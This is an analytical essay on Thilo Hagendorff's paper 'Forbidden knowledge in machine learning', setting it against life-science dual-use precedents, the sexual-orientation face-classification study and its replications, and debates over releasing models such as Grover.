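# Hagendorff's "Forbidden knowledge in machine learning" and the limits of machine learning publication

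## Forbidden knowledge before machine learning

Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. The phrase goes back to the biblical story of Adam and Eve, who ate from the tree of knowledge. Philosophers and sociologists now use it for research that a profession or a government holds back. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (November 2019) applied the idea to machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn patterns from data. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in August 2020.

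Machine learning researchers usually publish their papers openly, and often their code and trained models too. Hagendorff wants them to handle some of this work the way biologists, nuclear physicists and computer security experts handle theirs, by checking for possible misuse before publishing, sharing fewer details where the risk is high, and avoiding a few narrow lines of applied research. The proposal relies heavily on precedent from other fields. The life sciences have the longest public record of debating dangerous findings, but that record is mixed.

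### Nature, method and consequences

People forbid knowledge because of its nature, because of the methods needed to get it, or because of what would follow if it became public. Those who object to its nature mostly do so on religious grounds, believing that certain things are God's to know and that a human who finds them out has trespassed. Objections to method apply to results that only an unethical experiment could produce, however useful those results might be. Hagendorff deals only with objections to consequences, where someone may accept that the knowledge is legitimate and honestly obtained but still believe that other people will use it to do harm.

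Consequences are the hardest of the three criteria to apply. An ethics board can judge a method from the research plan, but to judge consequences it has to predict what strangers will do with a result. If the aim is to stop the research itself, that prediction has to be made before the result exists. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, count this among the basic difficulties of the concept, since nobody can predict the effects of knowledge they don't yet have. They add that what counts as forbidden changes with culture, political climate and the interests of researchers. Cloning and stem cells, for example, set off different debates in the United States, Britain and South Korea. Hagendorff accepts the point and ties his own judgments to the political and cultural conditions of the time.

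The biologist Robert Sinsheimer had earlier treated the problem mainly as one of timing, and in *The Presumptions of Science* (Sinsheimer, 1978) he preferred the word "inopportune" to "forbidden". He asked whether knowledge, like the genetic information in a growing organism, must emerge in the right order to avoid disaster. If so, a finding could be too dangerous for a society today but safe for it in thirty years. This idea is easier to act on than a permanent ban because it calls for delay. But an embryo inherits the program that sets the order, while science has no such program, so somebody would have to decide which knowledge has arrived too early.

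### Johnson on who decides

The philosopher Deborah Johnson thought that attempts to identify forbidden knowledge started from the wrong question. In *Forbidden Knowledge and Science as Professional Activity*, Johnson (1996) observed that the metaphor of forbidden knowledge, which comes from Genesis, has no obvious meaning for modern science, and used it to ask how much autonomy science should have. Johnson developed the argument more fully in 1999.

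Scientists have claimed freedom of inquiry on the ground that they seek objective, disinterested truth. Johnson argued that somebody always chooses which truths to look for, and that this choice reflects interests and values. The biblical picture also assumes a God who knows everything and can therefore tell which fruit is dangerous, whereas the people who would restrict research know only a little more than everyone else, if that. Since scientists are not disinterested and censors are not all-knowing, choosing what to research is a moral and political decision about priorities, which funders and universities make all the time. Johnson concluded that talk of forbidding knowledge distracts from the questions of who sets the direction of research and how, and that societies would settle the question of constraints if they chose those directions more carefully.

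This is a good answer to anyone who treats every limit as an intrusion on a neutral activity, but it helps a journal editor less. By the time a manuscript arrives, somebody has already chosen the direction, funded the work and obtained the result, so the editor can only decide whether to print it.

### What scientists accept

In 2002 and 2003, the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 academics, including microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists and drug and alcohol researchers. The first results appeared in *Science* in 2005. Half of those interviewed felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal funding for most embryonic stem cell research, and even more by unspoken rules, according to CBS News' *Scientific Method*.

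In the fuller 2011 account, respondents described science as open inquiry but readily named whole areas that they thought people in their field could not or should not study. They had learned these unspoken rules from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. One researcher thought it unwise, in the United States, to study whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, and told of a colleague who lost state funding over such a project and left the field. Others discovered that they had crossed a line only when legislators, journalists, activists or ethics boards objected. The constraint respondents mentioned most often was the expectation of sanctions. Scientists therefore already treat some knowledge as forbidden, but they avoid research because it is controversial, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is.

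Kempner and colleagues ended each interview by asking whether the respondent agreed with four statements. Of the 41 respondents, 28 agreed that scientists have a responsibility to report the truth whatever its ethical, legal or social implications, and 23 agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how, so at least ten agreed with both. They were far less divided about journals. Thirty-six wanted editors to reject papers whose data came from unethical methods. Only two thought an editor should reject a paper because its results would undermine or clash with societal norms, while 37 disagreed.

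Hagendorff mentions this poll as evidence of resistance to editorial rejection, but replies that editors might still reject papers for security reasons. The reply is fair, because the interviewers asked about norms, not misuse. Research that offends many people, such as a study of sexual behaviour, may not be the research that endangers them, such as a paper on a pathogen. The figures should also be treated with caution because the sample was small, came mostly from top-ranked American universities, and included only one computer scientist.

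Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness* reported on a survey of American life scientists about dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Respondents were more willing to accept restrictions on access to biological agents, and certification of researchers, than any control over the knowledge that research produces. Most wanted their professional societies to write a code of conduct, and only a minority supported more federal oversight. Their preference for controlling materials rather than knowledge does not carry over well to machine learning, where code and trained models are a large part of what someone would need to misuse the research.

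### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a more exact vocabulary for harm by consequences. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Hagendorff calls forbidden knowledge "akin" to this, but an information hazard may be small, or well worth accepting for the benefits, whereas calling knowledge forbidden implies that the risk is unacceptable. Bostrom makes no such judgment. The paper catalogues kinds of harm without assessing how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. The catalogue is broad enough to include the harm to a job applicant who loses the post to a rival who knew more.

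Some of its entries bear directly on publication. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest, and sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible. An attention hazard can arise even from material that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so anyone who points out the most potent ones saves an adversary a long search. People who write about defence can do this as easily as anyone else.

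Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to the information it is meant to hide. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, the book became a bestseller. An editor who cuts the technical details from a paper therefore addresses little beyond the data hazard. Readers still learn that the result is possible, and a public quarrel over the cuts brings it to more people's attention.

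### The life-sciences precedents

The best-known precedent restricted experiments but not publication. In July 1974, molecular biologists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk, but to hold off on the experiments that worried them most. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents failed to occur. The guidelines were still in effect in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a draft policy to replace them.

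Scientists who want their field to govern itself often take Asilomar as their model. It is a weaker model for limits on publication, because the participants worried mainly about accidents in their own laboratories and kept no results secret. Kempner and colleagues interpret self-imposed research moratoria partly as symbolic politics, in which scientists show restraint to reassure the public that they deserve its trust and money, and to keep outside regulators away.

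Deliberate misuse became a prominent concern after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. In 2002 *Science* published a paper on the synthesis of poliovirus without restriction, and an outcry followed. The next year the editors of a group of leading journals, 17 of them by the count of Kempner and colleagues, issued a joint statement acknowledging that an editor may sometimes conclude that "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". In that case the authors would have to modify the paper, or the journal would not print it. The editors gave no method for weighing harm against benefit and left the judgement to each journal.

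The US National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired its committee, identified seven classes of experiment that deserve review before they begin. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, through universities' existing biosafety committees, with a national board to advise them. The government set up that board as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

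In 2007 the board proposed a definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC), a category that some writers now want to extend to language models. It covers research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" does much of the narrowing, because almost any biology could contribute to harm by some roundabout route. The board also named seven categories of result that call for particular care:

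- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible
- creating a new agent or bringing back an extinct one

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals through the air. In December, the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such research, which ended up lasting a year. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication after a delay. One problem with the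 redacted versions was that nobody had a working system for getting the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them.

In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers were in print by the end of June. The attempt to withhold them delayed publication by some months and led to some clearer text, but it also drew worldwide attention to what the teams had done. The case also supports Johnson's complaint. NIH had funded the research well before any editor saw it, but the argument about whether it was worth the risk began only when the results were in. The government seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because in March 2012 it told its agencies to look for DURC in the projects they fund.

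American policy has since become much stricter about funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2024 DURC policy on 20 July, bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It defines this research by seven outcomes, very close to those on the board's 2007 list, and a risk of significant harm to society. A suspension of such funding, which began in May 2025, continues until the agencies have their own guidance and review bodies, and the policy gives them 180 days to write the guidance. The policy requires little of journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review, and it exempts purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

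The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories are so broad that they will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

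## Hagendorff's case for limits

Stable societies control most tools that people can use to hurt others, such as guns and chemical weapons. Hagendorff starts from the premise that software is harder to control. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* points out that anyone can copy a digital good at almost no cost and pass it on with few traces, so export controls and reporting duties are very hard to enforce. The developers of DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, stopped selling it shortly after its release, but people could still use it through various websites.

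Hagendorff next discusses deskilling, the fall in the skill needed to use a technique as ready-made tools appear. There would be little misuse if it took rare talent. In 2019, however, one free website wrote fake news on any topic, another generated faces of people who did not exist, and FakeApp let anyone make deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. Some laboratories withheld their largest models, but other people's websites offered much the same service. Hagendorff expects the number of people able to misuse machine learning to keep growing, and he assumes some of them will want to.

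Computer security researchers usually handle dangerous findings through responsible disclosure. Someone who discovers a flaw in a browser, for example, doesn't publicize it until the company has fixed it. This works only when there is something to fix, and a company can't patch the public's readiness to believe a convincing fake video. For harms that can't be patched, Hagendorff concludes that researchers have an ethical duty not to publish certain work, or not to do it.

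These steps conflict. If software can be copied for free and run by amateurs, it will leak despite restrictions, and Hagendorff admits that ways of controlling information are often highly unreliable. He therefore also wants societies to prepare for misuse through education, new anti-discrimination norms and technical defenses. His case for restriction is strongest if the aim is to give societies time to prepare.

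Hagendorff considers only findings that depend on machine learning, and mostly techniques that already exist, but his examples are still very broad. They include fake media, psychological profiling for political advertising, the prediction of depression from Facebook posts, and a poker program whose developers released only an outline of the code, to protect online poker. Some of his cases don't fit the idea of forbidden knowledge, because the companies involved abandoned products that worked badly rather than keeping dangerous knowledge from the public. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after a day because users had taught it racist language, and Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that discriminated against women.

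### Criteria, grades and measures

Hagendorff adapts five criteria from earlier work on dual-use technology and gives each a low and a high end:

- **Magnitude of harm** runs from minor harm to single individuals up to casualties or major damage to whole societies.
- **Imminence** depends on whether someone could use the knowledge only in the remote future, or can use it now or soon.
- **Ease of access** depends on whether the knowledge and equipment are on sale, or a closed organization controls them.
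- **Skill needed** depends on whether a beginner with a manual could do it, or only an expert.
- **Awareness** depends on whether people failed to foresee the misuse, or can easily spot it.

Hagendorff adds questions from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, such as how likely the harm is, whether it is permanent, whether anyone can trace its source and whether victims can get redress.

The criteria have no weights or thresholds, so two reviewers could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether to publish. The preprint's table of criteria also mistakenly reverses the "ease of access" row, putting commercially available technology under "low" and classified knowledge under "high". The skill row is labelled sensibly, but a high rating there means less danger, since fewer people could do the damage. A reviewer who counted the "high" ratings could therefore rank a secret technique for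 experts as more dangerous than a free app. Reversing both rows would fix this. The criteria also leave out the good a finding might do and how much its publication would add to what an abuser can already do, and these omissions are harder to fix.

Hagendorff's scale of availability is more useful, because it gives authors options between publishing everything and nothing. It has eight grades: a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer can't run), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model, the source code and a ready-made product. Each step saves an abuser some work. Smaller choices matter too, such as whether to include comments in the code or the settings used in training. The order is debatable near the top, because someone who can't afford to train a large model may get more from the trained model than from the source code, though Hagendorff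 ranks the source code as the greater disclosure.

For controlling what gets out, he lists thirteen measures, adapted from the biosecurity expert Jonathan Tucker, and attaches a possible side effect to each.

| Type | Measure | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard law | Legal regulation | Stifles innovation, restricts scientific freedom |
| | Mandatory registration or reporting | Some research drifts into secrecy |
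| | Export controls | Black markets emerge |
| Soft law | Security guidelines | People don't follow them in practice |
| | Self-governance by organizations | Some organizations stay out |
| | International standards | Too abstract for specific situations |
| | Pre-publication risk assessment | Scientists play down risks in order to publish |
| Informal | Codes of conduct | Serve as a fig leaf against criticism |
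| | Information sharing | Partners abuse the confidence |
| | Risk education | Empowers malicious people |
| | Whistleblowing channels | Whistleblowers suffer reprisals |
| | Transparency | Gives people ideas for abuse |
| Technical | Central access licensing | Power concentrates in a few organizations |

Pre-publication risk assessment would give journal editors options besides accepting or rejecting a paper. They could ask for a staged release, in which the authors publish in steps and watch for misuse, or send the work only to selected readers. But companies have no comparable review process, and any author can post a paper on a preprint server first. Hagendorff also notes that researchers who withhold work lose reputation, other scientists find it harder to check their results, and some organizations may withhold work as a marketing strategy.

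Under central access licensing, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives approved users access through an interface. The developer can then limit how often they use it and ban certain uses in its terms of service. Hagendorff expects this to make abuse less likely but not to prevent it. He models sharing between organizations on computer security, where companies already exchange threat warnings through dedicated platforms. His strictest rule would confine sensitive findings to people in the same meeting, and his loosest would allow them to go to a fixed list of trusted partners.

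He also proposes a state AI agency, modeled on the authorities for nuclear energy or civil protection. It would monitor new technology, help keep some information classified, tell the public that such information exists, and promote tolerance and equal rights. Until a country has one, research teams, universities, editors and independent committees would share the job. Hagendorff blames the risk on the political and cultural climate in many parts of the world, but that climate would also influence a state agency. This weakens his plan, because a government that persecutes gay people should not be trusted with research on how to identify them.

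### The face study

One of Hagendorff's main examples of such research is *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018). Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photos from public profiles on an American dating site, all of white users who described themselves as gay or straight. VGGFace, an existing neural network for recognizing the same person in different photos, converted each face into a long list of numbers. They then trained simple statistical models, separately for men and women, to tell gay users from straight users by those numbers.

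The accuracy figures refer to pairs of people, one gay and one straight, so guessing would score 50%. With one photo per person, the model picked correctly 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photos, it reached 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw one photo per person scored 61% and 54%.

Those figures are easy to misread because gay people are a small minority of the population. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, ranked by a model as accurate as their best one. Of the 100 men ranked highest, 47 would be gay and 53 straight. That is nearly seven times as many gay men as a random draw of 100 would be expected to include, but a government that acted on the list would accuse more straight men than gay ones.

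Wang and Kosinski thought that the model relied heavily on face shape, and noted that this fitted a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, suspected that it was picking up grooming, glasses and camera angle instead. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that seven yes/no questions, on matters such as eyeshadow, hair length and outdoor work, could identify which of two women was a lesbian 70% of the time, one point below the model's score from a single photo. They also argued that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller.

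Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work for a master's degree in South Africa, using 20,910 photos of people from many countries. From one photo, his version of the neural-network model scored 68% for men and 77% for women, whereas the original had done better on men. A model that used only the positions of facial features scored 62% and 72%. Leuner then shrank each picture to a grid of 25 colored squares, which removed the shape of the face, and a model trained on those did just as well, at 63% and 72%.

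Leuner also tested some of the rival explanations. He found only weak correlations between sexual orientation and the angle of the head, and accuracy hardly changed when he balanced the men's photos for facial hair or glasses, so no single one of these cues explains the result. But all the straight users' photos came from one dating site, while most of the gay users' photos he downloaded came from two others that catered only to gay men or only to gay women. As Leuner acknowledges, different sites may compress pictures differently, and a model could learn to detect that.

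Later evidence also suggests that the predictions rely on cues other than the face. In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) covered all but a thin border of background in dating photos, and the remaining pixels still predicted orientation better than chance. So did three numbers giving the brightness of each color channel. Kosinski and Wang count this study and Leuner's as successful replications, which is fair if the claim is that dating photos reveal orientation, but neither study shows that the shape of a face does. Kosinski and Wang reply that the threat to privacy may remain even if the cues are all grooming and lifestyle, since people make many of those choices unconsciously. That is true of photos people post themselves, but a model that relies on such cues might do much worse on passport photos.

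Hagendorff doesn't rate the study on his own criteria, but most of the ratings are easy to supply. The harm is imminent because the software and the photos were already widely available. Access is easy, and the skill needed is modest, since a master's student could rebuild the model. Awareness is high because the authors warned of the danger and *The Economist* put the study on its cover. Magnitude is harder to rate. It counts as low because the technique targets individuals, but as high because, as Leuner notes, at least eight countries punished homosexuality or homosexual acts with death.

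Wang and Kosinski's study went well beyond a detailed paper on the scale of availability, because they also posted anonymized data and analysis code. Leuner did not name the dating sites he used. Hagendorff presents this as a way of reducing the threat, but Leuner's stated reason was to protect the privacy of the people in the photos. Withholding the names would hardly slow down an abuser, who could use any large dating site.

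The criteria therefore establish that someone should have reviewed the study before publication, but not what the reviewer should have decided. Easy access and low skill requirements make the technique more dangerous, but they also mean that withholding the paper would have protected fewer people, since others could build the same thing from standard parts. Hagendorff concludes only that such work calls for "stronger caution". A restriction would also have had a drawback, because critics used the published details to show that the model might be detecting eyeshadow and camera angles. Without those details, it would have been harder to correct a government that had heard rumors of a machine that could read sexuality from bone structure.

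### "Someone else will"

Researchers often defend risky work by saying that if they don't do it, someone else will. One of Hagendorff's two replies is that moral behavior is contagious, so a scientist who abstains sets an example that others follow. The studies he cites are about things like the spread of solar panels between households and the shift to sustainable diets, and their findings transfer poorly to research. Hardly anyone sees an experiment that a laboratory decided not to run, while neighbors can see a solar panel on a roof. A scientist who abstains also leaves the discovery, and the credit, to a rival, whereas a household loses nothing when the house next door copies it. Finally, a single laboratory that publishes can undo the restraint of all the others, but every extra solar panel does some good regardless of what other households do.

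His other reply is that discovery is never certain, so researchers who use the excuse can say only that others *might* do the work "with a certain likelihood". He is right, and this matters a good deal when that likelihood is low or when a delay gives people time to prepare. But he also writes that in many cases it is "only a matter of time" before the methods become more widely available. The reply is strongest for research that few others could do because it needs rare skill or expensive equipment, and weakest where deskilling has gone furthest, which is where Hagendorff sees the growing danger. Somebody else would very likely have done the face study.

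### Limits on sharing or on inquiry?

Hagendorff concludes that the idea of forbidden knowledge should limit how researchers share their insights, but should not constrain science or the pursuit of "legitimate research questions". Earlier in the paper he goes further, saying that researchers must refrain from doing or publishing research in certain areas, and that publication limits would be unnecessary if nobody pursued obviously harmful lines of work. He rejects any restriction on foundational research because its uses are too varied, but he would consider restricting very specific applied work, for instance on synthetic media. He concedes that even this undermines scientific freedom. He ultimately recommends combining abstention from specific research, restrictions on what is released, and education about the risks.

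The word "legitimate" can reconcile these passages if the work Hagendorff wants researchers to avoid was never legitimate, but he offers no test for legitimacy. It is simpler to take the earlier passages at face value. He wants foundational research left alone, a few applied projects dropped, and most of the remaining decisions made at publication. This position is defensible, but it limits inquiry, and he should have said so in the conclusion.

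### What changed between preprint and journal

The journal version of *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* is worded more cautiously than the November 2019 preprint. In the preprint's abstract, Hagendorff promised "norms" for deciding when to prevent the spread of information. For the published abstract, he changed "norms" to "deliberations" and added that the framework was "tentative", but he still promises norms in the introduction.

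Some of the changes affect the argument. The preprint's "fundamental premise" for handling forbidden knowledge was that people with malign motives will always exist and will exploit whatever is technically possible. The published text keeps this prediction but no longer makes it the guiding premise. It adds that the mere possibility of someone doing harm can't be the main reason for restricting knowledge excessively, and that one has to look at who the likely offenders are, what skills they need and how much damage they could do. This is an improvement, because the old premise would have justified restricting almost anything.

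Hagendorff also defends open access, which makes publicly funded work available to the public, lets others check and replicate it, and saves them from repeating experiments. He warns that organizations may call results forbidden for economic reasons, or to attract attention by being mysterious. He doesn't say how to weigh the benefits of open access against the risks, and admits the trade-off can be difficult.

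Between the preprint and the published version, Hagendorff dropped a claim about psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits. He had suggested that numerous harms, such as "election rigging", could have been avoided if the scientists behind psychological profiling had kept their work private or never done it. The preprint did not show that the profiling changed votes or that nobody else would have developed it, and the claim depended on both. The published version still discusses Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the center of the scandal, but no longer claims that secrecy would have prevented the damage. Hagendorff also became more careful about the face study. He wrote in the preprint that Leuner had confirmed its findings, but in the journal he wrote that Leuner had confirmed "some" of them and left open how far the model relies on biology or on grooming.

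In the published conclusion, Hagendorff also answers an objection that the preprint did not mention, that a survey of technologies open to misuse is itself a hazard. He grants that his survey might give offenders some vague inspiration, but replies that it contains no practical instructions, that this weak harm doesn't outweigh the value of starting the debate, and that only a public text can reach policymakers and researchers around the world. The answer is convincing, since most of his examples had already appeared in the news or in published papers. But it depends on weighing the benefits of publishing against the harm, which none of his five criteria requires. Kosinski and Wang defend their own paper in much the same way.

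## Critics, and those who would restrict more

Few people have answered Hagendorff directly. Senent and Bueso (2022), in *The Banality of (Automated) Evil*, give the fullest response, and they want to restrict more than he does. Most other writers on the question wrote before his paper appeared or do not cite it.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) uses Hagendorff's work but credits it to a 2011 article by Kempner and her co-authors. It discusses forbidden knowledge as one of four ways to prevent the misuse of language technology. It describes a framework for assessing forbidden knowledge in machine learning, mentions the framework's grades of availability, and quotes a sentence about the technology's "general capabilities, which are applicable to countless varying purposes". The framework, the grades and the sentence are all Hagendorff's, and the 2011 article proposed nothing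 similar. *Thorny Roses* leaves Hagendorff out of its reference list, so counts of his citations will miss it. The mix-up may have happened because he cites Kempner for his definition of forbidden knowledge.

They also simplify his position. They write that the framework's inventors think it infeasible to halt machine learning research in harmful directions, but Hagendorff said that only about foundational research and would consider restricting some narrow applied work.

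### Regulate the misuse instead

Kaffee and colleagues contrast forbidden knowledge with a 2009 argument by Gary Marchant, a legal scholar, and Lynda Pope against using the law to forbid science. Marchant and Pope wrote ten years before Hagendorff, mostly about biotechnology. They thought such laws would be unenforceable, badly drafted, soon out of date and easy for politicians to exploit, and that lawmakers would fail to foresee where research leads.

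Scientists can avoid a national ban by going abroad, as some stem cell researchers did. International bans are hard to agree on even when nobody defends the research. Every country that stated a position at the United Nations wanted to ban the cloning of people, but the effort failed because they disagreed about cloning embryos for medicine. Legislators also write poor definitions. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, bills in five American states defined human cloning in a way that seemed to outlaw identical twins but did not cover the technique that had produced Dolly.

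Marchant and Pope would ban research only in extreme cases, and would otherwise let it proceed and control the harmful uses, as societies do with cars and dynamite. They argue that nobody can reliably predict which research will do harm, and that research that looks dangerous may lead to a defense against the danger. Bad laws can also last for decades. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found traces of possible carcinogens in most foods, but Congress didn't update the law until 1996. Politicians' other goals can also get in the way of a ban. Some members of Congress held up a ban on cloning people, which almost everyone supported, because they wanted it to cover medical cloning too.

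This is a strong case against legal bans, but Hagendorff relies mostly on other measures. Marchant and Pope also suggest codes of conduct and, for dual-use work, limits on publication. Their objections apply mainly to his proposals for legal measures and a state AI agency, and their position is much closer to his than Kaffee and colleagues imply.

Regulating misuse runs into the same problem with borders. A law against fake pornography can't easily reach an anonymous person in another country, who is harder to find than a laboratory. The approach also assumes that somebody else will deal with the consequences, which is a poor division of labor if no regulator is ready to do so. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may make their decisions without morally appraising the likely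 uses of the knowledge. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* gives the example of mathematicians who, when asked whether they would publish an algorithm that could break encryption, typically said that they would post it online immediately because it was their right.

Kosinski and Wang considered the consequences of their study of faces and sexual orientation and concluded that they had to publish. Holding back the findings, they wrote, "could deprive individuals of the chance to take preventive measures" and lawmakers of the chance to protect people. Hagendorff quotes this defense and finds it naive, because they also hoped for a society of tolerant, well-educated people, and he saw political trends going the other way. But elsewhere he accepts most of their reasoning. He writes that societies can prepare only for threats they know about, and that scientists who work for intelligence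 agencies may have a duty to warn the public.

A warning, however, needs much less detail than a research paper. Kosinski and Wang could have told lawmakers what the software did without posting their analysis code. It is also unclear what preventive measures a gay man in a hostile country could take once his photograph is online.

Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, made a more practical case for openness. In 2019 Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a program that writes fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and learn to detect it. Hagendorff lists Grover among the free online tools that make misuse easier. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) interviewed Zellers for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and summarize the reasons for releasing it: malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, defenders need to know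 what an attack looks like, and secrecy is a weak form of security.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that the best existing detectors could tell machine-written news from human-written news with 73% accuracy. A detector based on Grover itself reached 92% against Grover's articles, and the team took this as a reason to make strong generators public.

The result shows that defenders should have Grover, but it doesn't show that everyone should. The team seems to have recognized this, because for several months it sent the larger trained models only to researchers who asked by email. Public release also gives attackers the detector, so they can discard every article it catches and post the rest. The team found that the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector had many of them to train on.

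Zellers also supported some limits on publication. Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, sketches a system in which researchers who upload a potentially dangerous model to a public repository would first share code from a smaller version. Other researchers in the field would study it, and reviewers could vote on whether to release the trained model. Zellers admits that the plan has unsolved problems. The plan is similar to Hagendorff's pre-publication risk assessment, except that reviewers from the field would do the job he gives to journal editors.

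### Who gains more from publication

Defenses of openness like Zellers's come from computer security, where responsible disclosure ends in publication. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made the comparison explicitly. He had criticized OpenAI for delaying the release of its text generator GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model in full, he said that such models did carry dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

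Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at Oxford, think AI researchers borrowed this conclusion without checking whether it fits their field. They wrote independently of Hagendorff, whom they don't cite, and presented their paper three months after his preprint appeared. Their model compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so a paper could do badly on it and still be worth publishing.

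Attackers gain less from published research if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other anyway. Their gain also depends on whether they come across the research and understand it, and on how much of what they need is in the paper. They may also be able to use knowledge meant for defense, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it.

The same two questions apply to defenders. A warning, for example, is worth little if they already know about the threat. But for defenders there are three more:

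- How many more people will work on a solution once the research is public?
- Does a good solution exist? It may take only a small repair, or the weakness may be fundamental. Detecting the attack may be enough to stop it, or the attack may overwhelm any defense.
- How hard is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it? A website's owner can change its code in one place, while new locks or new habits require action from a great many people.

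Publication makes the most difference to moderately skilled attackers, who can use a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Which attackers these are depends on what researchers release. An original idea mainly helps the highly skilled, code helps the less skilled, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the argument that another team would soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a better answer to "someone else will" than Hagendorff's hope that other researchers will copy restraint, because it doesn't depend on anyone following an example. But a researcher who wants to know whether withholding one particular paper will protect anybody still has to guess what other teams will do.

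The answers to most of these questions favor publishing software flaws. Attackers are fairly likely to find a flaw themselves, programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it. The case for publishing flaws in physical locks is much weaker. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

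Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles a flaw in physical locks more than a flaw in software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no software update can change. Detection software might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and wrongly flagging real ones. Telling people to distrust what they hear or read also burdens them, and may make them doubt things that are true.

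Shevlane and Dafoe also expect many defenders to learn less from publication than attackers do. When the misuse would happen on a platform such as Facebook, the defender is a company with many AI researchers, who are likely to make the discovery anyway. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security.

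The point about Facebook is weaker than the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, such as governments, because there are many others with less talent and computing power. The same is true of defenders, and a small newspaper or university laboratory may depend entirely on published research. The balance also varies within AI. Hagendorff's list of dangerous applications includes programs that find software flaws, and the computer security model fits these well because somebody can repair the flaws.

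Publishing the face study probably did little to help either attackers or defenders. Attackers hardly needed the paper, and defenders can't fix a vulnerability that comes from people's faces. The warning was useful mainly to people who hadn't realized such software was possible.

### Questions that should not be asked

Senent and Bueso agree with Hagendorff that machine learning needs the idea of forbidden knowledge, but they would apply it before research begins. They write that trying to expose a protected characteristic such as sexual orientation is "a task that should not be undertaken in the first place". People in many countries suffer violence because of their sexual orientation, and the people whose photographs are used never agreed to take that risk. If the research has no benefit that could justify the risk, reviewing it just before publication is too late.

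They support this with Deborah Johnson's 1996 suggestion that science aims at knowledge for the good of humanity, which would give societies a reason to forbid research that works against that aim. Johnson is an awkward source for them because she came to see talk of forbidding knowledge as a distraction. The good of humanity is also too broad a test to help a funder choose between two proposals, unless one is clearly bad.

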